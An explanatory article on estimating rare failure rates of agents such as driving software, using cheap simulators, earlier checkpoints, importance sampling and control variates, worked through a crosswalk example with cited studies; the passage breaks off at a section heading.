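# Estimating rare agent failures with cheap simulators and earlier versions of the agent

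## What is being estimated, and why does it take so many runs?

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them over many steps, such as the controller of a walking robot, the software that drives a car, or a language model that operates a computer. Anyone who wants to rely on an agent needs to know how often it fails. A well-trained agent may fail once in ten thousand runs or once in a million. Estimating such a low rate takes a very large number of runs, because almost every run ends well and adds very little information. Structural engineers have long worked on the same problem. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) describes it for buildings in earthquakes and aircraft in turbulence, where each run of the computer model is slow and nearly all runs leave the structure intact.

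Testers can do fewer expensive runs on an accurate simulator if they also use a faster, less accurate one or reuse results from earlier versions of the agent. Both methods rely on evidence about a slightly different test or agent, so they carry a risk of error. Estimating the saving and the risk requires a few exact definitions.

### The failure probability

A scenario is everything the tester can set or record before and during a run, such as starting conditions, disturbances and random seeds. The tester also needs to state a distribution of scenarios, meaning how often each kind should occur, and a rule for what counts as a failure. The failure rate depends on both choices. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that the "failure" of an automated vehicle can mean a crash, a death, a near miss or a human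 taking over, depending on what the assessor cares about. Each of these has its own rate, and that rate would change if the distribution included more rain.

With both choices made, let I(x) equal 1 if the run in scenario x ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability p is the average of I over the stated distribution, whose density is π(x):

p = E[I(X)] = ∫ I(x) π(x) dx

Zhao and colleagues define their "probability of failure per scenario" by the same integral. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper on testing trained agents, separates the starting conditions, which the tester chooses, from chance events in the agent and its environment that the tester can neither control nor observe. With such events, each scenario has its own chance of failure somewhere between 0 and 1, and p is the average of those chances.

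Estimating p is different from searching for failures. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to black-box safety validation lists three possible aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, or estimating the probability of failure. A search may find fifty failures, but the tester can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how probable those failures are. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults were so rare that each appeared, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults would barely change p.

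### Plain Monte Carlo and its error

The obvious way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo: draw n scenarios from the stated distribution, run them all and report the share that fail. The error follows in two steps. Because I takes only the values 0 and 1, its square equals itself, so its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides that variance by n. The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p, is therefore

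relative error = √( (1 − p) / (np) ) ≈ 1/√(np)

The expected number of failures is np, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes a million runs at p = 0.0001. At the same p, an error of 30% requires only about 11 failures, or 110,000 runs, while an error of 5% requires four million runs. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of about 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² simulations.

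As Beck and Zuev point out, the accuracy of plain Monte Carlo does not depend on how many variables describe a scenario or on how irregular the set of failing scenarios is. It also requires no assumptions about where the failures lie. Most of the more sophisticated methods give up some of this robustness.

When p = 0.0001, 10,000 runs are too few for a reliable estimate. The test has a 37% chance of showing no failures, in which case the tester reports a rate of zero. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats such a zero as a substantial error because it differs from p by 100%. One failure gives an estimate of 0.0001, and two give 0.0002, twice the true rate.

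### Showing that a rate is low enough

A developer may only want assurance that p is below some limit ε. This takes fewer runs than estimating p to within 10%, which is often unnecessary, but it still takes a great many.

If all n runs pass, the tester can state with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 3/n. The chance of n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ and drops to 5% when np is about 3. Any p above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure with a probability of 95% or more. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read of complication rates of zero, and gave it for samples above 30. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* applies it to 100 low-risk heart patients who stay in unmonitored hospital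 beds. If none comes to harm, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that p < ε takes 3/ε runs without a failure, so a limit of 0.0001 takes 30,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues give a general minimum of 1/ε episodes. They use the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is good enough, and 300 million to be 95% confident by the rule of three. The same problem arises with a simulated humanoid in their paper, which fell only once in about 110,000 episodes.

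An agent is likely to complete 3/ε runs without a failure only if its true failure rate p is far below the limit ε. If p is half of ε, the agent does this only 22% of the time. If p is a tenth of ε, it does so 74% of the time. An agent just under the limit will nearly always fail at least once, and the tester must then run a longer test.

All these figures assume independent runs of one unchanging agent. Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates and changing environments violate this assumption in practice, which matters a good deal when an estimate uses results from several versions of the agent.

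### What makes a simulator cheap

*Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) calls a model high-fidelity if it is as accurate as the task requires, and low-fidelity if it estimates the same output less accurately. The labels depend on the task, so a simulator that is accurate enough to compare two braking rules may be the low-fidelity model in a test of the whole car. The high-fidelity source in that test may be driving on a real road.

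Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk as a pedestrian steps into the street. A cheap simulator can move both by simple equations and give the driving software the pedestrian's exact position. A high-fidelity simulator needs more computation because it models the full physics of the vehicle and generates the camera and laser-scanner data in which the software must find the pedestrian. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for collisions in such a scene with several pairs of cheap and high-fidelity simulators. In one pair, the cheap simulator advanced in steps of half a second and the high-fidelity one in steps of a tenth of a second. In another, the cheap simulator left out the filter that smooths noisy measurements of the pedestrian.

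They also tried their method on DriveSim, an industrial simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, where 4,060 simulation steps took 10 hours, or roughly nine seconds each. If a run lasted 50 steps, as in their tenth-of-a-second simulator, a million runs one after another would take about 14 years. Using parallel machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't lower the total cost.

The simplifications can cause false alarms, which Koren and colleagues call spurious failures, and can also hide real failures. For example, coarse time steps may produce a collision that finer ones would avoid, while a simulator with perfect perception can never show a crash that happens because the car failed to see the pedestrian.

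### Earlier versions as a cheap source

Earlier versions of the agent save computation because many of their runs already exist. A developer who trains an agent by trial and error collects hundreds of thousands of episodes along the way, each with a recorded outcome. A new run of an earlier version takes as much computation as a run of the current one, since the simulator is the same. But earlier versions tend to fail more often, so it takes fewer runs to observe each failure. A checkpoint (a copy of the agent saved during training) that fails once in 1,000 runs yields 100 failures in 100,000 runs, while an agent with p = 0.0001 yields ten.

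Uesato and colleagues rely on both advantages, and state their assumption that agents earlier in training fail "in related ways, to the final agent". An old version can be misleading in much the same way as a crude simulator. It may fail in situations that the new version has learnt to handle, and it may not have the failures that later training introduced.

### A running example

In an invented example, the agent's true failure probability in the expensive simulator is 0.0001. Type A failures, such as braking too late for a pedestrian in plain view, make up 80% of that probability. Type B failures, such as losing sight of a pedestrian in low sun, make up the other 20%. The cheap simulator assumes perfect perception, so it reproduces every type A failure but no type B failures. It also produces false alarms. Each cheap run takes one hundredth of the compute of an expensive run.

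| | Rate in the expensive simulator | Rate in the cheap simulator | Expected count in a million paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.00008 | 0.00008 | 80 in both |
| Type B | 0.00002 | 0 | 20 in the expensive simulator only |
| False alarms | 0 | 0.00008 | 80 in the cheap simulator only |
| All failures | 0.0001 | 0.00016 | 100 expensive, 160 cheap |

A paired run is the same scenario run in both simulators. The cheap simulator's recall is the share of the expensive simulator's failures, weighted by probability, that also occur in the cheap one, here 80 out of 100, or 0.8. Its precision is the share of its failures that also occur in the expensive simulator, here 80 out of 160, or 0.5.

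### Bias, variance and the uses of a cheap source

Running only the cheap simulator gives an estimated failure rate that settles at 0.00016, which is 60% too high. The tester can do 100 million cheap runs on the budget for a million expensive ones, which brings the relative sampling error below 1% but does not remove this bias.

The estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance is the scatter of an estimate from one repetition of the test to the next, and more runs reduce it. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average over many repetitions and the true value, and more runs of the same kind do not change it. The cheap simulator's two kinds of mistake can even cancel out. If false alarms were as rare as the type B failures it misses, its estimated failure rate would be exactly 0.0001, the correct value, even though some of the failures it counted were not real.

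Testers therefore keep some expensive runs and use the cheap source to choose which expensive runs to make, to correct an estimate made from expensive runs, or to replace some of them. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) divides the field in much the same way. It also counts previously generated data as a possible source, so results from earlier versions of the agent also fit.

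Choosing runs usually means importance sampling. The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution with density q(x), which favours failures, and then weights each result to undo the change:

estimate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = π(x)/q(x)

Suppose a tester knew a set of scenarios that has probability 0.001 under the stated distribution and contains every failure in the running example. If the tester drew only from that set, keeping the scenarios' relative probabilities, one run in ten would fail, and each failure would count with an importance weight of 0.001. About 900 runs would then give the 10% error that took a million before. Beck and Zuev describe the ideal proposal, which draws only failures. Every weight then equals p and a single run gives the exact answer, but the tester would have to know p already to construct this proposal.

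The estimate is unbiased as long as q is above zero wherever a failure is possible. If the set in the example left out all type B scenarios, the estimate would converge to 0.00008, and nothing in the results would show that they were missing.

To correct an estimate, the tester can use a control variate: a cheap quantity that is correlated with the expensive result and whose own average is well known. Let J(x) be 1 if the cheap simulator shows a failure in scenario x and 0 otherwise. The tester makes n paired runs and a much larger number N of cheap runs, all from the stated distribution, and computes

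estimate = (1/n) Σₙ I(xᵢ) + β [ (1/N) Σ_N J(xⱼ) − (1/n) Σₙ J(xᵢ) ]

where β is a number fixed in advance. Say 100,000 paired runs give 12 expensive failures and 20 cheap ones, while the large cheap sample puts the cheap rate at 16 per 100,000. The paired scenarios were evidently a little harsher than average. With β = 0.5 the correction subtracts half of the surplus of 4, and the estimate falls from 12 to 10 per 100,000. The bracket averages zero over many repetitions whatever the cheap simulator gets wrong, and this is why, as Chaudhuri and Willcox note, the estimator stays unbiased even when the cheap models have errors. Type B failures still count, through the expensive runs. A poor cheap simulator only makes the correction less useful.

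Replacing runs carries more risk. Testers usually replace them with a surrogate, a statistical model that is fitted to past runs and predicts the outcomes of new ones. Peherstorfer and colleagues observe that simply replacing the high-fidelity model with a low-fidelity one brings large speedups but leaves the result with a lower and "typically unknown" accuracy. Surrogate methods therefore use their remaining high-fidelity runs where the prediction of whether the agent fails is least certain.

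## How can a cheap simulator choose which expensive runs to make?

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that favours failures, and building one requires knowing roughly where the failures lie. The expensive simulator is a poor way to find out. In the running example, 100,000 expensive runs produce about ten failures. The same compute is enough for ten million cheap runs, which produce about 1,600 failures in the cheap simulator. Half of those are false alarms, but the tester only uses them to decide which expensive runs to make.

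Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues (2016), in *Multifidelity importance sampling*, turned this idea into a method on which much of the later work builds. It has five steps:

1. Draw n scenarios from the stated distribution and run them all in the cheap simulator.
2. Keep the scenarios that end in a cheap failure.
3. Fit a probability density q to the kept scenarios.
4. Draw m new scenarios from q and run each of them in the expensive simulator.
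5. Give each expensive failure the weight π(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by m.

The usual choice for q is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities, each with its own centre and spread. At the crosswalk, one density might cover scenarios in which the pedestrian steps out late, and another might cover scenarios in which the car arrives fast. The expectation-maximisation algorithm fits the mixture by repeatedly estimating how strongly each scenario belongs to each density, then adjusting each density's centre and spread to fit the scenarios that belong to it.

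*Combining multiple surrogate models to accelerate failure probability estimation* (Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox, 2017) restates the method and adds practical details. If none of the cheap runs fail, the method sets q equal to the stated distribution and becomes plain Monte Carlo. If only a few fail, the fit is unreliable, especially when many variables describe a scenario, and the tester should make more cheap runs. The total running time is that of n cheap runs plus m expensive ones, since fitting the density takes very little time. The cheap runs can account for most of this total. In the running example, a million of them take as long as 10,000 expensive runs and supply 160 failures for the fit.

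### Why the estimate is unbiased

The outcomes of the cheap runs do not enter the final average. They affect it only through q, and q cancels:

E_q[ I(X) π(X)/q(X) ] = ∫ I(x) [π(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) π(x) dx = p

This is why q only has to be above zero wherever a failure is possible. The second stage draws fresh scenarios from whatever density q the first stage produces, so their weighted average has expected value p even though q came from a random batch of cheap runs. Peherstorfer and colleagues proved in 2016 that this holds without any guarantee on the accuracy of the cheap model.

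Chaudhuri and Willcox require q to be above zero wherever the stated distribution is. This condition is stricter than the proof needs, but a tester can check it without knowing where the failures are. A Gaussian mixture meets it for any continuous variable, because its density is above zero everywhere. A distribution fitted to a categorical variable can fail to meet it. If a scenario includes a choice of road surface and the cheap simulator produced no failures on gravel, a simple fit to the kept scenarios gives gravel a probability of zero, and the estimate leaves out every failure on gravel.

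Even when the condition holds, the estimate may be useless. A failure ten standard deviations from the nearest bell has a positive density under q, but no realistic test will ever draw it. The squared relative error of the estimate is

(1/m) × ( E_q[ I(X) w(X)² ] / p² − 1 )

and it becomes enormous if some failures have a high density under π and a very low one under q.

In a 2017 paper, Peherstorfer and colleagues show how badly this can go, using a vibrating beam. The beam's length was random, with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The beam failed if its displacement passed a limit, which happened in about 0.05% of cases. They built two cheap models, one from 100 runs of the full model at random lengths and one that deliberately fitted only beams of length 1. They then ran each model on 100,000 scenarios to produce a proposal.

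The proposal from the first cheap model was centred near 0.95, and its estimates were about as accurate as those from a proposal built with 100,000 runs of the full model. The proposal from the second had a narrow peak near 1 and was low almost everywhere else. Its squared relative error stayed near 1, the same as for an estimator that always returns zero, even after 100,000 runs of the full model. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of full-model runs has a squared relative error of about 0.02, some fifty times lower.

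A poor cheap model harmed the estimates much less in the other test, which estimated how often a shock wave travels past a given point. The worst of three cheap models produced a proposal with nearly the same mean as the stated distribution, so its estimates were about as good as plain Monte Carlo's. A proposal is dangerous when it is both wrong and narrow, as it was in the beam test.

### Sampling only the cheap failures

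In the running example, suppose the tester draws only scenarios that fail in the cheap simulator and keeps their relative probabilities. The cheap simulator's failure rate is 0.00016, so the proposal is q(x) = π(x)/0.00016 on those scenarios and zero elsewhere. Every drawn scenario then has an importance weight of 0.00016, and the estimate is 0.00016 times the share of expensive runs that fail.

The cheap simulator's precision is 0.5, so half of the expensive runs fail. With m runs, the relative error of the estimated failure rate among these runs is √(0.5/(0.5m)), or 1/√m. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 expensive runs, compared with a million for plain Monte Carlo. For a general precision r, it takes 100(1 − r)/r runs. This number rises to 900 at a precision of 0.1 and to 9,900 at 0.01, so the method still needs far fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo when most of the simulator's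 alarms are false.

But the estimate converges to 0.5 × 0.00016 = 0.00008 instead of 0.0001, because the tester never draws a type B failure. The limit always equals p times the recall of the cheap simulator. This is why many proposals also mix in a share of the stated distribution.

The figure of 100 runs assumes that the tester already knows the cheap failure rate. If not, the simplest method is to make N cheap runs, rerun each failing scenario in the expensive simulator, and divide the number that fail in both by N. Reaching an error of 10% then takes about 1.25 million cheap runs, which produce 200 failures, of which 100 also fail in the expensive simulator. The total cost equals that of 12,700 expensive runs, still nearly 80 times less than a million expensive runs. Almost all of that cost comes from the cheap runs.

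Fitting a density requires fewer runs of the cheap simulator. A few hundred failures from it may be enough to fit the bells. The tester can then draw as many new scenarios as they need for the expensive stage without running the cheap simulator again, and can calculate each weight from π and q without knowing the cheap simulator's failure rate. However, some draws will fall outside both failure regions, and the weights will vary.

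### Several cheap simulators at once

A developer may have several cheap simulators and not know which one gives the best proposal. The beam test shows how much harm a wrong choice can do. Peherstorfer and colleagues (2017) build a proposal from each of the k cheap models and sample from their average, q = (q₁ + … + q_k)/k. This average is everywhere at least as large as each individual proposal divided by k, so no weight can be more than k times as large as it would be under the best single proposal.

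They combine the average with control variates and cite a proof that, with the best coefficients, the mean squared error is at most k times that of the best single proposal. In practice the tester has to estimate those coefficients. In the beam test, half of the runs in the combined estimate came from the bad proposal, but it was still about as accurate as the estimate from the good cheap model alone. Leaving out the control variates made little difference in either test.

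Averaging also helps in testing agents because the combined proposal covers every failure that any of its parts covers. A tester could pair the cheap simulator from the running example with another that models the car's motion crudely but includes a rough model of the camera. The first would supply type A failures, and the second might supply type B.

In *Multifidelity probability estimation via fusion of estimators*, Kramer, Marques and colleagues (2019) make a separate importance sampling estimate with each proposal and then take a weighted average of the estimates. The average is unbiased because every estimate is unbiased and the weights add up to one. With the best weights, its mean squared error is no higher than that of any single estimate. For independent estimates, these weights are proportional to one over the variance. For example, two estimates with relative errors of 10% and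 20% get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined error is 8.9%.

This guarantee doesn't protect a tester whose proposals miss failures. Suppose, in the running example, one estimate comes only from failures found in the cheap simulator and settles at 0.00008 with an apparent error of 10%. Another uses a broader proposal and is centred on the correct 0.0001 with an error of 30%. Weighting by apparent variance gives the wrong estimate about 93% of the weight, so the combined estimate is roughly 0.000081. Averaging the proposals is safer here because the broader proposal still supplies type B runs and the importance weights count them in full.

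### When even the cheap simulator rarely fails

If the probability of failure is one in a billion, a tester would need 100 billion runs in the cheap simulator to collect 100 failures. The cross-entropy method needs fewer runs because it approaches the failures in stages. It requires a score for how close each run came to failing, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian.

In the first round, the tester runs scenarios from the stated distribution, takes the worst 10% by this score and fits a proposal to them. In each later round, the tester draws scenarios from the latest proposal and refits it to the worst 10%, using importance weights to correct for the change of distribution. The rounds continue until the worst 10% are all real failures. Each round makes failures very roughly ten times more common, so rarer failures need more rounds. The method is named after its fitting rule,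 which picks the density from a chosen family that is closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by cross-entropy.

Every round of the cross-entropy method takes a full batch of runs. In *Multifidelity Preconditioning of the Cross-Entropy Method for Rare Event Simulation*, Peherstorfer, Kramer and Willcox (2018) therefore do the early rounds on the model that needs the least compute. They pass the finished proposal to the next model up as its starting point, and continue until they reach the model that needs the most compute. They compared this with the ordinary cross-entropy method, which uses that last model in every round.

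| Test problem | Random inputs | Failure probability | Saving in total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction | 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | up to about 100 times |
| Heat conduction | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | up to about 100 times |
| Heat conduction | 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 10 times |
| Hydrogen combustor | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ | up to about 10 times |
| Hydrogen combustor | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 100 times |

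For the rarest event in the heat problem, the ordinary method took about ten rounds on the finest grid. The staged version took six rounds on the coarsest grid, three on the next and one on each of the four finer grids. In the combustor problem with two inputs, the fastest model was an interpolation through only four runs of the slowest one. It was a poor approximation, and correcting the proposal took three rounds on the middle model, but one round on the slowest model was then enough.

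In that combustor test, building the proposal became more than 100 times faster, but the total time fell by a factor of ten at most because the final expensive runs took as long as before. A cheap simulator mainly saves the effort of locating the failures. Peherstorfer and colleagues (2016) report speedups of up to several orders of magnitude, which call for the same caution. Their baseline is importance sampling that uses only the expensive model, so it also needs expensive runs to build its proposal.

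The theory behind the staged method requires the models to agree closely only near the boundary between passing and failing. A cheap driving simulator could be wrong about how much room the car leaves on an easy approach, as long as it was accurate for near misses. The method is harder to use on an agent whose runs are only marked pass or fail, because there is no worst 10% to select in the early rounds.

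### Langevin sampling

Gaussian mixtures become hard to fit when a scenario has many variables, and somebody has to choose the number of bells. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, do without the fit and define the proposal directly from the cheap model:

q(x) = π(x) exp( −ℓ tanh h(x) ) / Z

Here h(x) is the cheap model's safety margin in scenario x, which is negative when the cheap model fails. The tanh function maps this margin to between −1 and 1. The parameter ℓ sets how strongly the proposal favours scenarios where the cheap model fails, and Z makes the density integrate to one. With ℓ = 5, the ratio of the probability of a clear cheap-model failure to that of a clearly safe scenario is up to about 22,000 times higher than under the stated distribution. The density is positive wherever π is, and no weight can exceed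 Z times e^ℓ.

The tester estimates Z from a large number of runs in the cheap simulator and draws scenarios from q with a Langevin algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly takes a small step from the current scenario towards likely scenarios and failures in the cheap simulator, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that makes the sequence settle into the distribution q. It needs the derivative of the cheap simulator's margin with respect to every scenario variable. This derivative is available when the simulator is a simple equation or a neural network, but not for many driving simulators.

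Cheng and Doostan report lower errors than plain Monte Carlo, especially with many variables and few expensive runs. They tested the method on a formula for water flow through a borehole with 8 variables, an artificial function with 1,000 variables, a composite beam, and a heat problem with a neural network as the cheap model. But the failure probabilities were mostly between 1% and 5%, far above one in ten thousand. They also treat the compute for cheap runs as negligible, and typically make about a million of them. If a cheap run takes a hundredth of the compute of an expensive one, a million cheap runs take as much compute as 10,000 expensive runs.

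Choosing ℓ gets harder as failures get rarer. One of their two procedures tunes ℓ on a pilot sample of expensive runs, but they warn that this sample may contain no failures. With 100 pilot runs and p = 0.0001, it contains none 99% of the time. The other procedure tunes ℓ on cheap runs alone, as if the cheap model's failures were the real ones.

In the paper's analysis, the variance includes a penalty for scenarios that fail in the expensive simulator but look safe in the cheap one. The paper treats the probability of such a scenario as the key measure of how well the two simulators match, but measuring it takes many expensive runs. The sampler can also introduce bias if it settles in one group of failures and never reaches another, so the paper suggests starting several chains from different scenarios.

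Giving the cheap model its own failure threshold is simpler and would help with any of these methods. They did this in their experiments because the cheap and expensive outputs were sometimes on different scales. In the borehole problem, failure meant a flow above 800 in the expensive model and above 1,000 in the cheap one. A tester of driving software could likewise count near misses in the cheap simulator as failures. That would lower the simulator's precision, which requires some extra runs, but might raise its recall.

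### Long runs and exploding weights

Most of these demonstrations involve one to eight random inputs. An agent that acts for 100 steps may meet a new disturbance at every step, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading, and the scenario is then the whole sequence x₁, …, x₁₀₀. Its importance weight is a product with one factor per step:

w(x) = [π(x₁)/q(x₁)] × [π(x₂)/q(x₂)] × … × [π(x₁₀₀)/q(x₁₀₀)]

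If a disturbance depends on what happened before, each density is conditional on the earlier steps. The average weight under q is 1 at any length, as long as q covers all of π, but the second moment of the weight, the average of w², grows with the number of steps. If the steps are independent and each factor has a second moment of 1.05, the product has a second moment of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of runs by the second moment, so at 100 steps, 1,000 weighted runs give about as much information as eight ordinary ones.

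A factor of 1.05 comes from a very small change. If a disturbance is normally distributed, moving its mean by μ standard deviations gives the weights a second moment of exp(μ²), which is 1.05 when μ = 0.22. Moving 100 disturbances by 0.22 standard deviations each has the same effect on the weights as moving one by 2.2.

The estimated failure probability can be accurate even when the weights have a large second moment, because its error depends only on the weights of the runs that fail, and a good proposal gives those runs small, similar weights. The error grows when the proposal also changes disturbances that don't affect whether the agent fails. Suppose that only the ten steps around the crosswalk decide whether the car hits the pedestrian, but the proposal shifts the disturbances in all 100. The factors from the other 90 steps multiply the second moment of the failing runs' weights by 1.05⁹⁰,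 about 81, so the tester needs at least 81 times as many expensive runs for the same accuracy.

The tester can therefore shift the distributions of a few influential quantities, such as the moment when the pedestrian steps out and the sensor noise in the last second, and draw everything else from the stated distribution. The factors for everything else then equal 1, and the estimate remains unbiased. Chance events inside the expensive simulator that nobody can control also have factors of 1, because they follow their usual distribution.

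The density is also hard to fit when a run has many variables. A run of 50 steps with two disturbances per step has 100. Fitting even a single bell-shaped density to them means estimating 100 coordinates for its centre and 5,050 variances and covariances for its shape. The 160 failures from a million runs of the cheap simulator are too few to determine that many numbers. The tester again does better with a short list of influential variables, but choosing them takes some understanding of how the agent fails.

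### Searching for failures is a different aim

In their crosswalk tests, Koren and colleagues also used failures from a cheap simulator to guide expensive runs, but only to find collisions, not to estimate their rate. They started from adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances at every step. Training rewards the adversary for causing a failure and penalizes it for unlikely disturbances, which pushes it towards the most likely failure. Training entirely in an expensive simulator takes a very large number of steps.

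They therefore trained the adversary in the cheap simulator first, then used the backward algorithm to carry its failures over to the expensive one. The algorithm treats the disturbance sequence that caused a failure in the cheap simulator as a demonstration. Training in the expensive simulator starts near the end of that sequence, where the adversary needs only a few more disturbances to cause a collision. Once it succeeds, the starting point moves back a little, and this repeats until the adversary can cause the failure from the beginning of the run. Along the way, it can change the sequence where the two simulators differ. In their case studies, this method found failures with far fewer steps in the expensive simulator than adaptive stress testing run only in that simulator.

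Another weakness of adaptive stress testing is that it tends to return to failures like those it has already found. To cover a broader set of failures, *Safety Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) proposes reinforcement learning across simulators of different fidelity, with the cheaper ones supplying much of the experience.

Neither search gives a failure probability. A well-trained adversary might cause a collision in its first hundred attempts whether the agent fails once in a thousand ordinary runs or once in a million, because its success rate depends on its own skill as well as the agent's weaknesses. The adversary also keeps changing during training, so the failures it causes don't come from a single distribution that the tester could correct for.

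To estimate a failure rate, a tester could stop training the adversary, make sure it can still choose every possible disturbance, and record the probability density of each choice. The adversary then serves as a proposal distribution. Its runs need importance weights with a factor for every step, and these weights can grow as described above. The same applies to methods that learn a proposal from earlier checkpoints of the agent. The tester can also use the search only to find failures, and add a bell-shaped component to the proposal around each new one. Fresh runs drawn from that proposal count towards the estimate with their importance weights, but the failures found by the search do not.

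## How can cheap runs reduce the error of an estimate made from expensive ones?

The importance sampling methods above use the outcomes of the cheap runs to build a proposal and then leave them out of the average. A control variate brings those outcomes into the estimate itself. With I and J again standing for the expensive and the cheap outcome,

p = E[J(X)] + E[I(X) − J(X)]

The failure rate in expensive runs equals the failure rate in cheap runs plus the average difference between the two outcomes (expensive minus cheap) on the same scenario. In the running example, the failure rate in cheap runs is 0.00016. Type B failures add 0.00002 to the average difference and false alarms subtract 0.00008, so the sum is the correct 0.0001.

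The first term needs only cheap runs, while the second needs paired runs. The tester saves expensive runs if the difference has a lower variance than I. In the running example, the difference is 1 for a type B failure, −1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, so its variance is almost exactly the chance that the simulators disagree. That chance is 0.0001, the same as the variance of I, so the tester saves no expensive runs.

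### The coefficient

The tester can do better by subtracting only part of J:

p = β E[J(X)] + E[I(X) − βJ(X)]

This holds for any number β. A type A failure now contributes 1 − β to the second average, a false alarm contributes −β, and a type B failure still contributes 1. The table gives the resulting variance for a single paired run, in millionths.

| Source of variance | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
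|---|---|---|---|
| Type A failures | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Type B failures | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The best coefficient is the covariance of I and J divided by the variance of J. When failures are rare, this nearly equals the cheap simulator's precision, here 0.5. Using this coefficient cuts the variance by 40%, the squared correlation between I and J, and lowers the relative error of the estimate from a million paired runs from 10% to 7.7%. No coefficient reduces the share of the variance due to type B failures, because J is 0 in all of them.

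The coefficient does not have to be exact, since *Ensemble approximate control variate estimators* (Pham and Gorodetsky, 2021) proves that any value between zero and twice the best one lowers the variance.

A 40% reduction is much smaller than the reduction from importance sampling with the same cheap simulator. A control variate does not make failures more common, so 10,000 paired runs still contain an average of one failure among the expensive runs.

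### When the cheap failure rate is itself an estimate

The tester rarely knows E[J] exactly and estimates it from k extra cheap runs. With n paired runs, this gives the control-variate estimator from the first section in a rearranged form:

estimate = (1/n) Σₙ [ I(xᵢ) − βJ(xᵢ) ] + (β/k) Σ_k J(xⱼ)

The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed β, however wrong the cheap simulator is, because the J terms cancel on average. This requires the paired and extra scenarios to come from the same distribution. Suppose the extra runs use a library of recorded scenes with too much rain, which raises the failure rate in the cheap simulator from 0.00016 to 0.0002. With β = 0.5, the estimate is then 0.00002 too high, an error of 20% that more runs will not remove. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) list this as a limitation of *Sim2Val*, a method for validating cars and robots, because developers tend to collect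 "interesting" or safety-critical scenes.

They also derive the variance of the estimator with the best coefficient, where ρ is the correlation between the expensive and cheap results:

variance = (1/n) × Var(I) × ( 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n) )

The factor k/(k + n) appears because the failure rate of the cheap runs has to be estimated. Using as many extra cheap runs as pairs gives half the variance reduction that would be possible if that rate were known exactly, and using nine times as many gives 90% of it. The best coefficient is also multiplied by this factor. In the running example, 100,000 pairs and 900,000 extra cheap runs cut the variance by 36%. Together they take as much compute as 110,000 expensive runs, and the resulting estimate is as accurate as one from 156,000 expensive runs alone.

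### Fitting the coefficient on the same runs

The tester doesn't know the best coefficient either, and normally estimates it from the paired runs. Luo and colleagues note that using the same runs for the coefficient and the average introduces a very small bias. The bias arises because the fitted coefficient and the correction it multiplies depend on the same random variation, so their product no longer averages to zero. Fitting the coefficient on separate data avoids this.

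For rare failures the size of the bias is easy to work out. The fitted coefficient is nearly the share of cheap failures among the paired runs that also fail in the expensive simulator. If the cheap rate is well known, the estimate becomes

estimate ≈ (cheap failure rate) × (share of cheap failures confirmed) + (share of pairs that fail only in the expensive simulator)

If the paired runs contain no cheap failures, the share can't be computed, so the tester has to set the coefficient to zero and the first term disappears. With 10,000 pairs this happens 20% of the time, and the estimate is 16% too low on average. With 100,000 pairs the expected number of cheap failures is 16 and the bias is negligible. So the bias is very small if the pairs contain more than a handful of cheap failures, but a reliable agent may not produce that many.

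Fitting the coefficient also adds variance. Pham and Gorodetsky split the runs into K batches and estimate the coefficient from the scatter of the batch averages. With one cheap simulator whose average is known, the resulting variance is (K − 2)/(K − 3) times what the best coefficient would give. The correction is sure to help only if K is greater than both 3 and 2 + 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the cheap and expensive results. This requires at least five batches when ρ² is 0.4 and more than 100 when ρ² is 0.01. Their proof assumes that the batch averages follow a normal distribution, so each batch needs a fair number of failures. At p = 0.0001, five batches with 20 failures each take a million runs.

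### Why the runs must be paired

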